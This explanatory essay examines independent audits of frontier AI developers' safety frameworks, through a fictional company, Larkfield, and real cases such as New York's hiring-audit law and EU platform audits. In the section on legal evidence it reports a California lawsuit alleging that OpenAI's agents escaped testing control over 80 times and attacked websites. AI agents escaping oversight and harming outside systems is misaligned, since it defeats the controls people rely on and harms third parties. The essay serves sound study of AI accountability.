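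Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary. An arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions.

Publishing a finding too early can be dangerous. If Larkfield announces that one of its models never had a biological test, the announcement tells a would-be attacker which model to try. Larkfield should first test the model or restrict its answers about biology. The 30 days that Illinois allows for publication should leave enough time to at least restrict the answers.

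### Whether to delay the next release

After a breach, a company could carry on as before, or it could delay certain actions, such as releasing a new model or using one internally. The delay could last until the company complies in a few key areas or complies fully.

Requiring full compliance gives the company the strongest incentive, but it would often stop releases over trifles. Suppose Larkfield's framework contains 40 commitments, and the company has an independent 2% chance of breaching each one in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is

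1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

Larkfield would have to halt releases in more than half of all years, possibly over a breach as minor as a training record filed late. If only breaches of five key commitments triggered a halt, the chance of one in a given year would fall to about 10%. Homewood and colleagues limit delays to key areas even in their comprehensive version.

Under one proposal, the company could define the key areas, and the actions it would delay, before the audit. Otherwise managers could decide afterwards that a missed test was not so important. But the proposal would also let the company ignore findings it disagrees with, which is a large loophole because managers who want to release a model have an obvious reason to disagree. They also have a reason to make a quick, superficial repair, so the auditor should confirm that the repair works before the delay ends.

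### One missed test, two arrangements

Larkfield releases a model on 1 March without running the required biological test. On 1 November, an auditor notices that the board's minutes include a test result for every release except that one. By then, Larkfield has released eight newer models.

| | Minimalist arrangement | Comprehensive arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why the audit took place in November | Larkfield chose the date | Larkfield has an audit every November |
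| Who learns of the breach | Managers and, normally, the board | Also major customers, industry bodies and government agencies, in confidence |
| What the public reads | An audit took place | A summary that includes the missed test |
| What happens to the December release | It goes ahead | It waits until Larkfield complies on biological testing |

Neither arrangement can undo eight months of use. Larkfield can test the March model now and, if the model crosses the threshold, add safeguards or withdraw it. It can also search any user requests it has kept for signs of misuse. If it had let people download the model's weights, it could not recall the copies.

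The comprehensive arrangement did not find this breach any sooner, because it also relies on a yearly audit. It would be much more likely to find a breach that left no trace in the minutes, since its auditors also read test logs and interview staff. Once the breach is found, the comprehensive arrangement puts pressure on Larkfield to act. Under the minimalist arrangement, managers could leave the March model as it is, and customers would not know about the breach.

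### When a finding becomes evidence

Larkfield's lawyers may like the comprehensive arrangement much less than its customers do. Suppose someone uses the March model to cause harm the following January, and the victims sue. If Larkfield left the model unchanged after the audit, the report would be strong evidence that it knew about the problem and did nothing. If it tested the model and added safeguards within a week, the report could help its defence. The audit increases the legal risk of doing nothing, but a company that doubts it will act on the findings may prefer not to learn about its breaches.

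The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows why developers might worry. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state cites OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that the company lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. The complaint's counts of the agents involved also match those that outside investigators published in August.

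Withholding information carries legal risks too. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

Companies had reasons to avoid written records of dangers long before AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document to sway a jury. The clearest evidence of harm from this comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance about how lawyers shape companies' responses to cyberattacks. They concluded that lawyers' efforts to keep information confidential often leave clients and society less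 secure. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told the researchers that they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses.

Attorney-client privilege keeps many confidential communications between lawyers and their clients out of court. Larkfield could ask its law firm to hire the auditor and then claim that the audit report was part of the firm's legal advice. US courts have rejected similar claims about reports on data breaches. In one case, a judge ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over a consultant's report even though outside lawyers had directed the work (Alston & Bird, 2021). The court found that Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice, and would have investigated the breach in the ordinary course of business. A yearly compliance audit looks even more like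 ordinary business than a breach investigation does. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) cites a lawyer who now advises companies to assume that privilege will not cover their communications with cybersecurity consultants.

Larkfield could protect itself more reliably by narrowing the audit. If the contract excludes biological testing, the auditor will never write the damaging sentence. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor left out and why, so that readers at least know about the omissions.

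### Ways to make candour safer

The least controversial remedy is to let the company correct factual errors in a draft audit report. Brundage and colleagues also propose recording the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration or a similar process.

Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to agree to an audit, but it would also let Larkfield read the draft on 1 November and cancel the audit on 2 November. The auditor should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

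Lawmakers can also protect drafts and notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests. The exemption does not mention lawsuits, so a court might still order Larkfield to produce them. A stronger law could keep drafts and interview notes out of court while leaving the company's own logs and the final report available to victims. Staff could then speak more freely, but victims might lose the clearest evidence of what managers knew.

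Brundage and colleagues support a narrow legal protection, or "safe harbour", for auditors and researchers who disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse confidential information. In a dispute, anyone claiming the protection would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer something similar now by promising in contracts not to retaliate against people who find weaknesses.

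These safe harbours protect the people who report a breach. Protecting the developer from liability is much harder to defend, because Larkfield could avoid paying for harm caused by the failure its auditor found. Supporters can reply that without some protection the company would never have commissioned the audit, and nobody would have known about the failure.

That reply is much weaker when the law requires the audit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues for mandatory documentation because companies otherwise have an incentive not to record dangers. In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material deviations from the act's requirements, and the developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Larkfield could not leave biological testing out of that audit if its framework required it, though its employees might still be reluctant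 to talk.

Courts could also make internal findings less important to lawsuits. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, the injured person should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Larkfield would then gain less from avoiding a written finding, because the people it harmed would have less need of one to reach a jury.

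### Who could stop the next release?

| Who | What they could do after the finding | Could they stop the December release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | Test or withdraw the March model and delay new ones | Yes |
| Board or its committee | Question managers and order repairs | Yes, if the committee has that power |
| Illinois attorney general | Sue for a fine | Not with a fine |
| Court | Order the company to change its conduct | Yes, if someone brings a case and wins an order |
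| Insurer | Raise the price of cover or refuse to renew it | No |
| Customers | Stop buying | No |

Managers can act fastest, but they have the strongest reason to go ahead with a release. Directors are better placed to decide, if the auditor reports to them directly. The White House accord already expects a board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find. Larkfield could go further and require the committee's written approval for any release after a breach in a key area.

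The Illinois attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, but the maximum is small compared with such a company's revenue. The act also bans materially false statements about compliance, so after the audit Larkfield would risk breaking the law if it kept telling customers that it tests every model. Victims cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws and could cite the published report in a negligence case.

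Insurers and customers can only make a release less attractive. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers are moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover such harm has little reason to press a developer to fix a breach. Customers have no leverage over a developer that sells nothing, and some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling their models.

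A court can order a company to stop, even without an AI-specific law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. But the state filed it about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but may not see a missed test as an emergency if it has not yet hurt anyone. Larkfield's board is probably the last realistic check on the December release.

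## Could audits reassure the public without making AI safer?

A developer can gain more from a weak audit than from no audit. Suppose the fictional Larkfield pays an auditor to confirm only that an officer signed every release. Larkfield can then truthfully advertise an independent safety audit, even though the company's biology quiz is so easy that no model could cross the danger threshold. Critics call this audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a practice look safer or more accountable than it is.

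Ellen Goodman, a law professor, and Julia Trehu raised this concern in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund think tank. They argued that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can give false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms, and so protect practices the audit should have exposed.

### How an accurate report can mislead

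The argument has three premises:

1. The company, or a standard friendly to it, decides what the auditor examines.
2. People read a pass on that narrow question as a pass on safety in general.
3. Because they feel reassured, they press less for stronger rules.

If all three hold, the public could be worse off than with no audit, even if every sentence in the auditor's report is true.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a broader version of the case in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that auditing can become a ritual that reassures people whether or not the work improves. Organisations also reshape themselves to be easy to audit. Larkfield, for example, might hire two people to file test certificates instead of the two biologists it needs to write a harder test.

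The premise about scope is well supported. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), writes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on developers' own tests or on assessors the developers selected. "Entirely" slightly overstates this, since government institutes also test some models, but developers choose most of their assessors. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, consider external audits better than internal ones, but only if the standards are credible. They think industry-written standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

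Evaluators' own standards can also be too lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has gaps. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also requires an evaluator to disclose that it is owned by a competitor of the tested company, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. In the paper's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister. He then takes funding from their father's charity, after the siblings had asked their father to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions, but most people who read that an evaluator "meets the independence standard" would not expect conflicts of interest like these.

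The premise that people read too much into a pass is plausible, given how often they misunderstand accountants' levels of assurance. The premise that audits weaken demand for rules has the least evidence, and events in 2026 both support and undercut it. The White House offered its accord as a stopgap while President Trump opposed federal legislation. But Anthropic, one of the signatories, has also called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Illinois passed its audit law that year.

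### What makes an audit hold someone to account

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, compares audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms. Much also depends on supporting institutions, such as a body that accredits auditors and helps them get access, and on what happens after the auditor reports. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini, recommends that audits be mandatory and use clearly defined standards, that companies disclose the key findings, and that auditors involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.

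An earlier study by Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), showed that an audit can lead companies to improve their products. Outsiders had tested facial analysis software from three companies, named the companies, and published how often the software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini checked again, all three companies had released new versions, and errors had fallen most for that group. Software from two companies that the first audit had not named still did much worse. The AI Now Institute credits audits of this kind with galvanising advocacy about the harms of AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the audit-washing argument.

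Nobody hired those auditors, and they didn't need permission to publish. A compliance auditor can't work that way, because only the company can provide the test logs and sign-offs.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year for racial and gender bias, and to post the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

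For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The employers were a random sample from a list mostly of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

Eighteen out of 391 is about 5%, but that is not the rate of compliance. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no covered tool, which the researchers call "null compliance".

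Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The law sets no passing mark, but an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, so its lawyers may well think it safer not to publish.

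Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are overall. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If 20 employers publish good results and only two publish bad ones, readers will see 20 good reports out of 22, or 91%.

The audits were also limited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 public audit reports they could find up to November 2024. They note that even some auditors who had done this work argued that it did not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

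In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

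The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement of the agency's rules generally.

New York partly fits the audit-washing argument. Employers controlled the scope of their audits and even decided whether they needed one. But so few published an audit that the audits probably did little to reassure the public.

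An audit law for frontier AI can avoid some of these mistakes. In Illinois, thresholds for computing power and revenue determine who needs an audit, so a developer has less room to decide that the law does not apply. The law will cover few companies, and journalists would notice a missing report. However, a developer still writes its own framework and could use it to narrow the audit.

### The EU's platform audits

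*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) contrasts New York's audits with the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. An auditor in New York only reports ratios, whereas an auditor under the EU law has to judge whether the platform complied with it. The EU auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to set out how it will make them or justify doing something else.

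The platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited Meta and Google, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. If Shea Brown's criticism of these audits is right, readers can learn more from them about whether a platform followed its policies than about what it recommends to teenagers.

The European Commission has not treated the audits as a substitute for its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly because the design of the platform's blue checkmarks misled users. It had opened that investigation two years earlier, before the first audits came out. This is some evidence that audits don't weaken demand for enforcement, at least where a regulator has its own powers and staff, but the White House accord has no such regulator.

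### Would current proposals avoid the same failures?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) says that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. One of its examples is New York's hiring law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

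Most current proposals cover consequential risks reasonably well, since the Illinois act and the accord both address severe dangers. Anthropic's yearly review covers them less well, because a reviewer who checks only procedure would not ask whether a report had overlooked a danger.

The proposals do much worse on the harms that people are most likely to experience. Most safety frameworks are about catastrophes, so a compliance auditor would have nothing to check if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself. Brundage and colleagues are an exception, because they want auditors to cover "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. A narrower audit can still be worthwhile, but a developer that tells parents it "passed an independent safety audit" would mislead them if the auditor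 had looked only at biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The Illinois act and the accord differ widely in how far they put protecting people ahead of protecting companies. The Illinois act requires developers to publish their results and does not shield them from lawsuits. The accord lets a company limit the findings to its board while advertising that it has an auditor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators sets the further conditions that a developer should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that evaluators should examine how the company trains, deploys and oversees its models as well as the models themselves. The accord's published terms require none of this. A company could meet all these conditions voluntarily, but the public would have to ask which ones it had met.

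### Is a modest audit better than none?

Defenders of modest audits can argue that they still find problems. An accountant with no knowledge of biology could discover that Larkfield tested an outdated model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial of a method for outside assurance, including on a tool at a public agency, and reports early evidence that the method identifies problems specific to each system. The systems were not frontier models. Still, if nobody will commission a more thorough audit, a modest one may prevent harm by catching an untested release.

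Modest audits also train auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes today's AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Auditors are unlikely to become good at checking frontier developers without first doing fairly basic checks.

Even weak audits can help outsiders expose weak enforcement if they are public. New York employers had posted 32 audits for anyone to read, which let the state Comptroller show that the city had missed problems. The Comptroller could not have done this if employers had kept the reports private, so this defence doesn't extend to an audit that only a company's board can read.

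The most practical reply is that the alternative may be no check at all, as in the California and New York State laws that passed without an audit requirement. People who hold out for an ideal audit might wait for years while developers check themselves. However, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that AI audits can deliver accountability if the government requires them and oversees professional auditors who follow established standards. If that is achievable soon, settling for weaker audits would mean giving up some of that accountability.

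The disagreement comes down to how much a weak audit reduces the chance of getting a strong one. Suppose a weak audit catches 20% of serious breaches and a strong one 80%. Without the weak audit, there is a 50% chance that lawmakers will require the strong one, and otherwise there will be no audit. The expected share of breaches caught is then

0.5 × 80% = 40%

If companies adopt the weak audit and the chance of a strong law falls to 40%, the expected share is

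0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

so the weak audit is worth having. If the chance falls to 20%, the expected share is only 32%, and the public would have been better off without it. The break-even point is a chance of one in three. Nobody has measured this effect for frontier AI, so confident claims on either side are guesses. The weak audit does look better if its results are public, since people can then see its faults and ask for more.

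### How to tell a weak audit from a strong one

A reader who has only the published report can still learn a good deal from it.

| Question | Signs of a weak audit | Signs of a strong audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided what to examine? | The company, before the auditor arrived | The auditor, who could widen the work |
| What was the standard? | "Best practice", or no standard named | A named and dated text, with promises too vague to check listed separately |
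| What was the evidence? | Policies and managers' statements | Logs, private interviews and cases the auditor picked |
| Could the company prepare for the tests? | It knew the questions | The auditor kept the questions secret |
| What does the report admit? | No failures and no gaps | Deviations, limits and omitted subjects |
| Who controlled publication? | The company could veto or rewrite it | The auditor, with every redaction marked |
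| What became of earlier findings? | The report does not mention them | The auditor checked the repairs |

Keeping test questions secret matters because a company that knows them can prepare its model to answer well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so this secrecy is already technically possible.

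Giving auditors generous access proves little by itself, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A good audit report gives the evidence for each conclusion, such as "we compared the fingerprints for all twelve releases".

Readers should also compare the company's announcement with the auditor's own conclusion. If Larkfield announces that "independent experts confirm our models are safe" but the auditor concluded only that an officer signed off on every model release, Larkfield is audit-washing, even if the audit is sound.

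A report without any failures is harder to interpret. With 40 commitments and an independent 2% chance of breaching each, Larkfield would have a spotless year about 45% of the time, so one clean report is no cause for suspicion. The chance of five in a row is

0.45⁵ ≈ 0.02

A company with that record may be exceptionally careful, but it is at least as likely to have commitments that are too easy to meet or an auditor that isn't checking thoroughly.
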